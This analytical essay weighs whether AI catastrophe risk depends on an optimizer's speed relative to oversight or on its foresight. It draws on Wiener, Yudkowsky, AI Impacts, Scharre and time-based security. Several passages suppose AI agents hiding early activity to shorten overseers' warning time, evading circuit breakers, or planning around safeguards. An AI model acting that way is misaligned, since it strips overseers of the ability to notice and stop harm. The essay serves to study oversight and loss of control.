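# Does danger from an optimizer depend on its speed relative to oversight, or on its foresight?

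## What an optimizer, foresight and an oversight loop are

According to the speed argument, the risk of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence depends on whether a system acts faster than the people overseeing it can notice and respond. On this view, whether the system plans ahead matters much less, or not at all. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machine speed in 1960, but much of the later writing on AI risk is about the danger of planning, where a system pursues an objective over many steps and works out that money, access or continued operation would help it achieve that objective.

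Many people already accept that AI can be dangerous without being malicious. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a catastrophe does not require consciousness, hostility or intent to harm, since badly specified objectives or careless institutions could be enough. According to the speed argument, the danger does not require planning either. To assess that claim, we first need a word for processes that push the world in a consistent direction, whether or not a mind is behind them.

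### Optimizers

An optimizer is a process that reliably pushes the world toward a narrow set of outcomes. This sense of the word comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who developed it in a series of essays in the late 2000s. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he imagines taking a car apart and putting the pieces together at random. Of the enormous number of possible arrangements, hardly any would carry a passenger anywhere. An optimizer produces such rare arrangements far more often than would happen by chance.

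A human engineer does this by designing. Natural selection also does it. A cat is at least as improbable an arrangement of matter as a car, and nobody designed it. Mutations arise by chance, but helpful ones tend to last because animals that have them leave more offspring. Yudkowsky admits that the label is only approximate in both cases, since neither people nor evolution has fully consistent preferences.

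He also proposes a way to measure optimization in his essay *Optimization*. The method ranks every possible outcome by the process's apparent preferences, counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one, and divides that count by the total. If the result is one in a million, a random pick would do as well about once in a million tries, and the process has exerted roughly 20 bits of optimization power, because it takes about twenty halvings to get from a million down to one. He concedes that nobody can do this count for a cat or a company, but the measure clarifies what "narrow" means in the definition.

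Yudkowsky's test for whether a process is an optimizer is whether treating it as one helps anybody predict it. Without some such test, the word might cover everything, even a rock rolling downhill. Someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. To predict where billiard balls will stop after a shot, however, one has to follow the collisions.

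A process can narrow the future to a small set of possible outcomes without wanting anything. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalls that he reached the general idea of such a process while writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect, neither intelligent nor evolved, that forced events toward one result. He says that "goal" is a word about minds and tempts people to imagine a creature with desires.

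The definition also leaves out time, which matters more here. The count of outcomes is the same whether the process took an afternoon or a billion years. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if you ignore time and resources, the "best" method is usually exhaustive search, which tries everything. Yudkowsky treats efficiency separately and reserves the word "intelligence" for optimization that uses few resources. So knowing that something is an optimizer, or even how powerful it is, doesn't tell you how fast it works.

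### Blindness and foresight

Optimizers also differ in how they find their targets. Suppose the target is a better eye.

Suppose a mutation gives a few animals slightly sharper sight. They survive a little more often and leave a few more young, and after many generations the whole population has the sharper eye. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* explains that a second mutation that helps only when the first is present gives almost no advantage until the first has become common, so the improvements have to arrive more or less in sequence. Nothing checks a variant before it appears in a living animal, where its effects on survival and reproduction are the only test.

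This method can get stuck. The human retina is built backward, with the light-sensitive cells at the back and the nerves emerging at the front, which creates a blind spot. Yudkowsky uses this example in *An Alien God* to show what selection cannot do. Turning the cells around would help only if the nerves moved as well, and no single mutation does both. An animal with half the change cannot see, so it leaves fewer descendants, however good the finished eye would have been.

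An engineer with the same problem would sketch the half-turned retina, see that it fails, and cross it out, wasting only some paper. She could then draw the cells and nerves turned together, or add a part that is useless today because she plans to connect something to it next month. Planning ahead like this is a large part of why a programmer can produce in an afternoon the sort of complex mechanism that natural selection needs millions of years to assemble.

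A blind optimizer improves only by trying variants in the world and keeping what works, with no model of what comes next. Foresight, or lookahead, means using a model to compare the consequences of actions before taking any of them. The model can be a drawing, a simulation or a thought, as long as the optimizer uses it to reject some options before trying them.

Real cases often combine planning with blind selection. Every firm in a market may plan carefully, while the market itself has no plan and keeps whichever firms make money. Planners may also control what looks like blind selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply to people who expect evolution to shape AI, points out that human buyers and developers currently select among AI systems, and that they can look ahead and may favour docile ones.

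Some machines neither plan nor improve. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", which together reliably keep a house tidy without comparing alternatives. Whoever wrote the rules presumably had foresight, but the machine has none while it runs. The speed argument is about the foresight of the running process, so this machine counts as lacking foresight, even though it doesn't learn by trial as a blind optimizer in the strict sense does.

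### The oversight loop

An oversight loop is the cycle in which someone or something notices a problem, decides what to do and acts to stop it. For example, a driver sees a fallen tree across the road, decides to brake rather than swerve, and presses the pedal, all in a second or so. An automatic emergency brake does the same with a sensor and a rule, so the overseer doesn't have to be a person.

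Lawmakers still tend to want a person to do the overseeing. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for doing this, argues that people who call for human oversight typically don't specify what it should consist of, and that it can easily fail.

The car example comes from AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki page by a research group that collects arguments about the future of AI. A car's total stopping distance includes the distance it covers while the driver is still reacting, so even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to react. In an example with invented numbers, the car travels at 20 metres a second, the tree comes into view 80 metres ahead, and the brakes need 30 metres to stop the car. The driver therefore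 has 50 metres, or two and a half seconds, to start braking if she is to avoid the tree.

The end of those two and a half seconds is the point of no return, after which stopping the process no longer prevents the harm. Warning time runs from the first detectable sign of a problem to the point of no return, so here it is two and a half seconds. Response time runs from the same first sign to an action that halts the process. The driver stops short of the tree if her response time is one second, but hits it if she is fiddling with the radio and takes three.

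Warning time and response time are both measured from the moment the sign becomes visible, whether or not anyone is looking. Inattention therefore adds to the response time and leaves the warning time unchanged, but higher speed shortens the warning time. At 40 metres a second, the same brakes need about 120 metres to stop the car, so it passes the point of no return before the tree is visible. The warning time is then zero, and a more alert driver would not help.

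The definition specifies "the harm in question" because different harms can have different points of no return. A driver who brakes slightly too late will wreck the car but may well live, so the point of no return for the car comes earlier than the one for her life. Likewise, a society could be too late to prevent a financial crash and still have years to prevent anything worse. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish recoverable catastrophe from extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent loss of human influence, and they insist that evidence for the first is not evidence for the others.

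Policy writers have started to use a measure close to warning time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) ranks AI risks by urgency, which depends on the harm already occurring, how quickly it spreads and how long the window for intervention stays open, and it rates potential consequences on a separate scale. That separation seems right, because a loss can be trivial even when the warning time is very short. For a catastrophe, the process has to act faster than its overseers can respond and also be capable of enormous damage, and speed alone does not make it capable of that.

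### The dispute

People who write about AI risk often cite evolution and markets to show that an optimizer can do harm without wanting anything. The standard biological example is the ichneumon wasp, which paralyses its prey so that its larvae can eat the animal alive. Yudkowsky notes in *An Alien God* that the wasp could also anaesthetize its victim with little extra effort. But a gene for doing so would not leave more copies of itself, so evolution doesn't favour it, and nobody is in charge of the process who could change that. TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* argues that where stealing trade secrets is profitable and hard to detect, firms that do it will tend to outcompete firms that don't. Competition among AI systems could likewise favour those with weaker guardrails, even if none of them is malicious or sentient.

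The usual reply is that people have managed these processes tolerably well, by breeding crops, developing vaccines and regulating industries. On this view, a process without foresight is manageable because it cannot anticipate what its overseers will do. Yudkowsky himself ends his essay on evolution by saying he is glad to have "a Creator I can outwit". *The HAL dilemma*, a Brookings commentary, makes the same distinction. It contrasts the mindless algorithms behind the Flash Crash of 2010 with an AI agent pursuing a harmful objective. Such an agent might learn to avoid triggering stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move abnormally.

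Corporations make the reply harder to assess. Grace points out that they are powerful and goal-directed, and that their goals differ from humanity's, yet people can mostly control the problems they cause. Corporations also plan, so if people can manage them, foresight alone does not make an optimizer unmanageable, and something other than a lack of foresight must limit corporations. Grace mentions several possibilities, including that corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them to some extent.

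Defenders of the speed argument say that evolution and markets were manageable because they were slow. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument about evolution. Humans take about two decades to produce a new generation, whereas factories might turn out new hardware in days and computers can send code across the planet in seconds. Selection acting on AI code would then be far faster than the process that produced the retina. *Why AI risk might not be about superintelligence* adds that a destructive variant would only have to gain enough access and "act faster than we can respond". It would not need to survive for long or decide to hurt anyone.

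Neither post offers measurements. The first post's author also expects AI systems to generate new code largely by learning, which is not random, so the fast evolution the post describes would not be entirely blind. Still, the evolution of large animals has been both blind and slow, so we cannot tell from its record which property made it manageable. Separating the two requires examples of fast processes without foresight, and of slow processes that did or did not escape their overseers.

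The speed argument has two versions that are easy to confuse. The weak version is that a catastrophe does not require foresight. Establishing this would take only one clear case in which a process with no lookahead passed the point of no return before anyone could stop it and did catastrophic damage. Someone can accept the weak version and still think that planning greatly increases the danger.

The strong version is that once relative speed is fixed, foresight makes no difference. Suppose two AI agents are in a company's network. Each will do irreversible damage ten minutes after the first visible sign, and the security team needs an hour to shut either of them down. One agent planned the damage, and the other will cause it through trial and error. According to the strong version, they are equally dangerous. Refuting that version would take two processes with the same warning and response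 times, where only the planner causes a catastrophe.

Such a pair may be hard to agree on. If the planning agent hides its early activity, as Brookings fears, the first detectable sign comes later and the warning time shrinks. A defender of the strong version can say that this agent is simply faster relative to its overseers, which the theory predicts is dangerous. An opponent will answer that it became faster in that sense only because it could look ahead.

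## The argument that speed matters more than foresight, premise by premise

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago on what could go wrong with machines that learn, and *Science* printed the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). American manufacturers went from using seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 to about 7,500 in 1961, according to Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004).

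Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it only after it had finished. He was answering the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. Over a limited range of tasks, machines already worked far faster than people, so a criticism of what a machine was doing could arrive long after it had stopped mattering. He compared this to driving a car, which may hit a wall before we can react to what we see and stop.

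The machine doesn't have to be more intelligent than the people running it. Wiener says machines can outdo people at a task without exceeding human intelligence in any way, because they are faster and more precise.

Wiener also uses an analogy from neurology to distinguish two ways of losing control. A paralysed patient cannot move his muscles, while a patient with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because he gets no reliable signals about the position of his body. An operator with a working off switch can be in the ataxic patient's position. If the machine handles data faster than the operator can follow, Wiener writes, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He made the same point in the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961) against people who kept telling him that learning machines were safe because anyone could switch them off. He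 replied that you have to know the danger point has come to switch a machine off in time, and that having built the machine does not guarantee that you will know.

Wiener's best-known illustration is Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop. In *Cybernetics*, the boy never learned the stopping spell, or has forgotten it, so he snaps the broom in half, and both halves go on carrying water until the sorcerer comes home. His trouble there is mostly ignorance, and a slower broom would only have taken longer to flood the house. In the Chicago lecture, Wiener changes the story slightly by having the boy search his master's library for the spell, and says he might drown before he finds it. The broom's speed matters in this version, because a broom that fetched one bucket an hour would give him plenty of time to search.

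The broom carries out one instruction over and over without planning, so it illustrates danger without foresight. Much of the lecture, though, is about machines that look ahead a little. The checkers programs of the day scored the possible next moves before choosing one, and the better programs adjusted their scoring based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener worried about the unexpected strategies of such machines as well as their speed, and he did not try to say how much of the danger came from each.

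Near the end, Wiener argues more generally that the trouble comes from the mismatch in time scales, and that similar problems arise whichever side is faster. His example of the reverse case is a scientist working within the slow process of science, where fifty years are like a day in one person's life. She sees only a small part of what she is contributing to, and she can only partly check whether it still serves the ends she cares about. Wiener's warning therefore applies to slow processes as well as fast machines, because the danger depends on how long the process takes compared with how long its overseers take to respond. A process that takes a century to do its damage can still be dangerous if the institution overseeing it needs two centuries to change course.

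### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the most famous checkers program, so he was one of the programmers losing to their own machines. He published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, does not work by magic and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that has not been put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* quotes wording in which Samuel contradicts Wiener by name.

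Samuel and Wiener disagreed about whether machines can be original. But even if Samuel was right that they can't be, and that they have no will, this would not refute the speed argument, which is about machines of that kind. The broom has no will and adds nothing to the boy's order to fetch water. The house floods because the broom follows the order faster than the boy can cancel it.

One part of his reply does bear on the danger. If every intention in the machine goes back to instructions that somebody gave in advance, then somebody had the chance to check them in advance. The difficulty is with the subsidiary intentions, which follow from the programmer's rules. She could in principle work them all out, but the machine may have acted on them long before she finishes, which was Wiener's original complaint.

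Wiener and Samuel ended up agreeing more than their quarrel suggests. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, Wiener blamed the danger on intellectual laziness. If people let cleverer machines take over, he said, that would be suicide, not assassination. Samuel had written in the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He was still unpersuaded when he reviewed one of Wiener's early papers (Samuel, 1981), and called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession". Yet he quoted with approval Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of the machine come from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any independent will. In the same comments, he credited the computer with a million-fold speed advantage over the brain.

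Wiener was afraid of human mistakes carried out at a million times human speed. Samuel's better evidence was that two decades had passed and computers had done a great deal of good. That is evidence against predictions of disaster by 1980, but it is weak evidence about machines with far more access to the world than the computers of 1981 had.

### The version from AI Impacts

Wiener mostly had one machine and its operators in mind. In a 2024 AI Impacts page, Katja Grace, with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, applies the idea to a whole civilization. The argument has four steps. First, advancing AI may tend to produce very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. Second, faster change leaves people less able to control what happens, because they need time to make choices that are better than random. Third, events could become so fast that human involvement is negligible.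 Fourth, if people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it is likely to be bad by their standards.

Besides braking, control here includes noticing problems while they are small, foreseeing and preparing for them, and understanding a situation before choosing what to do about it, all of which take time.

The fourth step is the boldest and goes beyond Wiener, whose machine is dangerous because somebody gave it the wrong purpose. On AI Impacts' account, the absence of human choice is enough to make a bad future likely, even if nobody made a mistake. Presumably the reasoning is that people would like only a small fraction of possible futures, so a process that nobody is guiding probably won't lead to one of them. That may be right, but it needs a separate argument.

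The page also lists four kinds of speed that could be at issue:

1. AI systems act much faster than the human activity they replace.
2. Developers produce new AI systems much faster than earlier technologies of similar impact arrived.
3. AI systems produce other new technologies, such as weapons, much faster than people did.
4. Changes in technology change society much faster than before.

These speeds call for different overseers. An operator might have seconds to respond to a misbehaving AI system, while a legislature might have years to respond to a change in the job market, and both could be too slow. A remedy for one kind of speed may do nothing about the others. For instance, a limit on how many actions an AI agent may take per minute would not slow the release of new models.

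Wiener's car and broom illustrate the first kind. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of security risks in critical infrastructure, describes another example, a "speed-oversight gap" in which AI systems that carry out decisions at machine speed can outpace human monitoring and approval. Some actions are then irreversible before anyone has looked at them. AI Impacts treats the first kind as a form of another argument, in which people lose control because AI is superior to them.

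AI Impacts supports its argument by quoting the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worried in 2021 that very little calendar time might separate the first serious warnings from the arrival of highly capable, strategically aware agents. The agents that arrive too quickly in his scenario are planners, so he almost certainly thought that planning mattered.

### The argument in five steps

The five steps below are a new reconstruction of the argument in terms of warning time and response time. Neither Wiener nor AI Impacts puts it that way. The steps keep Wiener's misdirected machine but leave out AI Impacts' claim that the future goes badly whenever people stop choosing it.

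1. While a misdirected optimizer runs, the harm it does grows.
2. Overseers avert catastrophe by stopping it before the point of no return.
3. Whether they can do this depends on how the warning time compares with the response time.
4. A blind process can have a warning time shorter than its overseers' response time.
5. So relative speed, and not foresight, decides whether there is a catastrophe.

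Premise 1 holds for the broom and for a factory in Wiener's lecture that keeps making bottles nobody will buy, but it does not hold for every process. A fire that reaches a river may burn out without firefighters. Other processes do all their damage at once, so there is no growth to observe and probably no warning time.

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, and the interesting disagreements are about what counts toward the response time. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as a capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene "while intervention can still alter the outcome". It distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. If a company's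 engineers could shut down a system in one second but would need two days to find an executive willing to approve it, the company's response time would be two days. Better detection tools, including ones built with AI, could shorten the response time.

A quick reaction ends the response time only if it works. The apprentice broke the broom promptly, but the water kept coming, so his response time had not ended, and he now had two brooms to stop.

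Premise 4 is a modest claim. Neither time is defined in terms of foresight, so a blind process can in principle have a short warning time. We would need historical evidence, rather than stories about brooms, to tell whether a blind process has ever outpaced oversight when a catastrophe was at stake.

### Getting the purpose right before starting

Premise 2 is weaker than it looks because stopping a process is not the only protection against it. Wiener himself wrote that if a machine will act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to interfere, its users had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". If the purpose is right, they don't need to stop the machine. For example, an automatic emergency brake acts before the driver could object, but it does what the driver wants.

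Speed is dangerous in combination with a mistake, so a lot depends on how well people can find their mistakes before they start the machine. Wiener's main example is discouraging. He expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. The machines would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear war to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's definition of winning differs from what the country wants, the machine may win by that definition and destroy the country. In the 1964 interview, he added that nobody could reliably supply the right definition, because expertise requires experience and there are no experts in atomic war.

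Less extreme cases have the same difficulty. People usually discover that they asked for the wrong thing when the system produces some of it, and they then change the instructions. This oversight loop takes time. Without that time, they have to specify the purpose correctly on the first attempt, which is much harder.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods to AI, similarly concludes that a controller who gets feedback too fast to react to may have to act on predictions instead, and that predictions about a complex, fast AI system may be poor. Overseers therefore need more foresight the faster the optimizer is, even though the speed argument plays down the optimizer's own foresight.

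Wiener wanted machines that would show what happens if someone pushes the button under many different circumstances, and indicate when not to push it. Such a rehearsal lets people find some mistakes while they are still harmless, but only those that the rehearsal is realistic enough to reveal. People can also decide not to start. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an irreversible decision is under control only if someone can prevent or constrain it before its consequences are locked in.

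None of this helps much with a blind process such as an epidemic, because nobody was there to choose a better purpose for it. When people do set up a process of trial and error, they choose the test each variant has to pass, but not how it passes. Wiener's magical stories fit that case well, because the magic in them grants exactly what people asked for.

Premise 2 needs a qualification, because overseers can also avert catastrophe by setting a safe purpose, limiting what the process can reach, or never starting it. Once a process with a harmful aim and wide reach is running, they have to stop it in time.

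### From the weak version to the strong one

With that qualification, premises 1 to 4 support the weak version of the speed argument, that catastrophe does not require foresight. A blind process can cause a catastrophe if it has a harmful aim, it can do enormous damage, and its warning time is shorter than the response time. But even this conclusion assumes that the process can do enormous damage, which none of the premises establishes.

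Step 5 is a much stronger claim. If a process without foresight caused a catastrophe, that would show that foresight isn't necessary for one, but not how much foresight adds to the danger. Similarly, many fires start without petrol, but petrol still increases the danger of fire.

The gap is easier to see in the notation of probability. Let C stand for catastrophe, W for warning time, R for response time and F for the amount of foresight the optimizer has. According to the weak version, the probability of C is greater than zero for at least some processes in which F is zero. According to the strong version,

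P(C | W, R, F) = P(C | W, R).

The equation means that if you know the two times, you learn nothing more about the chance of catastrophe by also knowing how far ahead the optimizer plans. Philosophers of science would say that relative speed screens off foresight. The equation has to hold for every process and every level of foresight.

The equation follows from the premises if the word "only" is added in two places. If stopping the process is the only protection, and whether overseers stop it depends only on which of the two times is shorter, then foresight makes no difference to the danger. But adding those words already assumes the strong version. Wiener's advice about purposes is a reason to reject the first "only", and accepting the second assumes what was in dispute.

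The strong version can also become true by definition, if investigators measure the warning time after a disaster by working out when the harm became unavoidable. Any harm that became unavoidable before anyone could respond will have happened, whether or not the process that caused it planned ahead. For the claim to be informative about risk, W and R have to be estimates that someone could make beforehand, where W is how long a process would need to do its damage if it kept going and R is how long its overseers would need to stop it.

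Once W is an estimate, the strong version must also assume that a blind process is as likely as a planning one to reach the end. In the earlier example, two agents in a company's network each had a warning time of ten minutes. If both run into an expired password after four minutes, the planner may work out another route, while the agent that relies on trial and error may be stuck for a week. A defender of the strong version could say that the second agent's warning time was a week all along, but she would then be measuring it after the fact again.

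Even if the equation held, foresight could still be important. When someone falls onto concrete, the injury depends largely on the speed of impact, and once we know that speed, the height of the fall hardly matters. Height is still worth worrying about because it determines the speed. Foresight could be important in the same way if, for instance, a planner can shorten the warning time by hiding. The strong version is useful in practice only if people can judge an optimizer's speed relative to its overseers without first assessing how well it plans.

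A limited search found no author who defends the strong version outright. Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest. They distinguish two threats, that people don't understand the AI systems they build and that they build them faster than anyone can check them, and they regard the second as a choice. In their view, the critical moment may come when people decide that understanding can wait, rather than when a machine becomes smarter than they are. But their subject is who has the authority to stop an AI system, and they don't compare systems that plan with systems that don't. They also repeat a UN scientific panel's warning that today's safeguards may not hold once AI systems can understand them and plan around them, which they would have no reason to mention if they thought foresight made no difference. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* treats a slow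 controller as only one of several routes to loss of control.

Wiener did not defend the argument either. In *Cybernetics* he describes fights between a mongoose and a cobra, partly from having watched one. He sees no reason to think that the mongoose is faster or more accurate than the snake, yet it almost always wins. The cobra makes each strike as a separate act. The mongoose feints, learns the rhythm of the strikes, moves a little earlier each time, and finally bites when the snake is stretched out and cannot react quickly. It creates this opening by anticipating the snake, even if the final bite could be described as a race that the mongoose wins.

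### Two objections to the argument

One of several counterarguments that AI Impacts lists to its own argument is that it seems to support concern about a wide range of technologies, and it is unclear whether it can be used to predict which of them are worth worrying about. Someone applying the argument to railways and the telegraph, which also sped up events, would have predicted disaster from both, so it is a weak guide to AI.

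This is a strong objection to AI Impacts' four steps, because the second step applies to anything that makes change faster. The reconstruction applies to fewer things, because it requires a process with a harmful aim, harm that keeps growing while the process runs, and a warning time shorter than the response time. For a catastrophe, the process must also be capable of enormous damage. An airbag inflates before anyone could intervene, but it goes off only once and at worst injures the people in one car. A machine that launches nuclear missiles automatically meets every condition if its definition of victory is wrong. The argument should apply to that machine, so it is not a flaw that the machine needn't involve advanced AI.

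If we accept that answer, capacity for damage mostly determines which of these examples count as dangerous, and speed matters rather little. Anyone who wants to use the argument to single out AI therefore has to show separately that AI systems could do damage on that scale. Many of the usual reasons for thinking so involve planning, so foresight may still be part of the case for AI risk even if it isn't a premise of the speed argument.

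The other objection is that deliberate steering may have little to do with whether civilizations survive, and may never really have happened. Societies have come through plagues and wars with leaders who misunderstood what was happening, perhaps through luck or because the damage stayed local. If so, people would lose less than AI Impacts supposes when events become too fast to steer.

This is mainly a problem for the fourth of AI Impacts' steps, where a bad future follows from the lack of human choice. The reconstruction requires only interventions more modest than steering a civilization, such as operators shutting down a faulty machine or a regulator recalling a drug, and these plainly work some of the time. Adaptation that nobody directs also takes time. Farmers who change crops without a master plan still need a few bad harvests to learn from. A process too fast for deliberate oversight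 might also outrun that kind of adjustment, so the objection does not show that speed is harmless.

Premise 1 is in doubt if most harmful processes stop by themselves long before they threaten a civilization, because late overseers will then often find much less damage than the argument implies. AI Impacts says only that the role of steering is unclear, and neither its page nor Wiener's lecture offers evidence about how often harmful processes stop by themselves.

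## When a response comes in time: the conditions in numbers

People use the word "speed" for at least three rates. A process's action rate is how many things it does in a given time. Its search rate is how quickly it improves through trial and error or planning. Its growth rate is how quickly the harm it causes increases. These rates describe a single process, unlike AI Impacts' four kinds of speed, which are about where in society things accelerate.

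A process can be fast in one respect and slow in the others. A program that places thousands of orders a second on a stock exchange acts very quickly, but if its rules are fixed, it never gets better at trading. A chain letter acts slowly but spreads quickly. If everyone who receives one takes a day to copy it out for three friends, and nobody breaks the chain, nearly five million letters will arrive on the fourteenth day, and the wording will not have improved.

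The growth rate affects the warning time most directly, but the other two rates can change it. A faulty trading program loses money faster if it makes more trades per minute, and a virus that improves may infect more people each day.

### How long trial and error takes

Biologists can estimate how long natural selection takes to spread a helpful mutation through a population. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the usual approximation:

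generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s

Fixation means that every member of the population carries the mutation. N is the population size, ln is the natural logarithm, and s is the advantage the mutation gives. If carriers have on average 1.03 times as many children as non-carriers, s is 0.03.

While the mutation is rare, the number of copies multiplies by about 1 + s each generation, so it takes roughly ln(N)/s generations to get from one copy to a large share of the population. The animals without the mutation then decline at about the same rate, which takes about as long again, so the total is roughly 2 ln(N)/s generations.

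A mutation with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. It needs only 875 in a population five times as large, because the time grows with the logarithm of population size. The size of the advantage matters much more. A mutation with a 1% advantage needs 2,763 generations to spread through a population of a million.

For a species with 25 years between generations, such as humans, 768 generations take about 19,000 years. For bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, they take about 11 days. Selection has no foresight in either case, but it is about 650,000 times faster in the bacteria.

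These figures leave out the wait for a mutation that succeeds. A new mutation with advantage s has about a 2s chance of spreading, so one with a 3% advantage dies out 94% of the time, usually because its first few carriers are unlucky. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million bases, any particular mutation appears about once every hundred generations. The average wait for one that spreads is therefore about 1,700 generations, which is longer than the spread itself takes. Among a billion bacteria, the same mutation would appear about ten times every generation, so there would be almost no wait, and the spread would take about 19 days.

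Eleven days is an illustration, not a forecast. The actual time could be longer, because bacteria outside a laboratory often divide more slowly than every 20 minutes, or shorter, because a mutation that protects them from an antibiotic can give them an advantage far greater than 3%.

It is also close to the time that public health agencies allow themselves. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* describes a target, proposed in July 2021, for agencies to detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authorities within one more day, and have an early response in place within another seven. An agency could meet the whole target and still take 15 days, by which time our bacterial mutation would have reached the whole population.

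Many agencies are slower than that. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* reviewed 41 selected events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Agencies detected 54% of the events within seven days and completed the early response on time in 49%. The slowest detection took 157 days. Thailand seems to be faster. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events there between January 2024 and June 2025. The median time was zero days for detection and two days for the response, but only half of the events met the whole target, and none of those in hotels did.

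An agency with Thailand's typical times would act well before the eleven days were up if it noticed the mutation. But surveillance mostly detects sick people, and a mutation may spread widely before it changes how sick anyone gets. An agency can also complete its early response without halting the outbreak, so true response times are probably longer than these figures. Still, the comparison shows that a blind process can be far slower or somewhat faster than the same agency, depending on the length of the process's generations.

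The same goes for blind search in software. Yudkowsky jokes about a human planner who makes random changes to her strategy and waits 768 rounds of testing to adopt a 3% improvement. That would take her a hopeless 64 years if each round lasted a month, but about 13 minutes if each lasted a second.

A high search rate is not harmful in itself, since the bacteria might only be getting better at digesting sugar. Whether overseers can stop a harmful process in time also depends on how the damage accumulates.

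### Damage at a steady rate

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security studied this problem for weapons that choose their own targets in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do, if it failed, before a human operator could correct it. This depends on the system's inherent hazard and the time from failure to corrective action.

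The inherent hazard depends on the task and on where the system performs it. A faulty self-driving car can do more harm than a faulty toaster, and more on a crowded street than on a closed track. For weapons, Scharre also considers how quickly they attack, how much ammunition they carry and how far they can reach.

How quickly a failure can be corrected depends partly on the type of human control. In semi-autonomous operation, with a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. If it attacks the wrong target, the operator can refuse the next attack. In supervised autonomous operation, with a human "on the loop", the machine carries on unless the operator intervenes, so the damage continues until the operator notices the failure, understands it and acts. In fully autonomous operation, the human is "out of the loop" and cannot intervene in time, so the damage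 continues until the machine finishes its task or runs out of ammunition.

These categories describe what the operator is allowed to do, but she may not be able to do all of it. Scharre says that letting someone grab the wheel of an autonomous car at highway speed in dense traffic is "merely the illusion of control", particularly if she wasn't paying attention. If the machine acts fast enough, a human on the loop is in practice out of the loop. Making the machine wait for approval stops it from acting faster than the operator can approve, but this only helps if she has enough information to judge and isn't approving everything out of habit.

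People can also notice a problem quickly and still fail to correct it. In June 2009, the airspeed indicators of Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots in control. Within eleven seconds, they correctly worked out that the indicators had failed. The plane was still flying normally, but they kept misreading what it was doing, made a series of errors and stalled it. All 228 people on board died. Scharre blames this partly on automation whose workings the pilots could not see.

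Scharre doesn't give an equation, but the simplest case is a system that does damage at a constant rate. If it does one unit of damage a minute and the point of no return is 1,000 units, its overseers have almost 17 hours to stop it. If it would run out of ammunition after 900 units, it would never reach that point, however slowly they responded.

A hundred identical systems that failed together would reach that point in ten minutes. Scharre thinks such a joint failure is a serious possibility, because a software flaw in one system is likely to be in all the others of the same type. He therefore wants militaries to consider the combined damage that all the copies operating at one time could do. The warning time falls by a factor of a hundred even if the copies don't coordinate and each works no faster than before.

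### Protection, detection and reaction

Computer security has had a similar rule since the 1990s. The security consultant Winn Schwartau set it out for practitioners as *Time-based security explained* (1998). In a piece for Times Higher Education, he recalls that he and a colleague worked it out on bar napkins in Warsaw while their hosts were five hours late. The rule is:

P > D + R

The defender stops the attacker in time if P > D + R, where P is protection time, or how long the defences hold up the attacker, D is the time it takes to detect the attack, and R is the time it takes to react.

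In a later magazine article, Schwartau applies the rule to a jewellery shop. One hammer blow breaks the window, so it gives no protection and P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second. Someone then has to call the police, who check that the call is genuine and send a car, and the robbers reckon that this takes two minutes. They therefore have 121 seconds in the shop, which Schwartau calls the exposure time. The owner's risk is whatever they can carry off in that time, which is Scharre's damage potential applied to a burglary.

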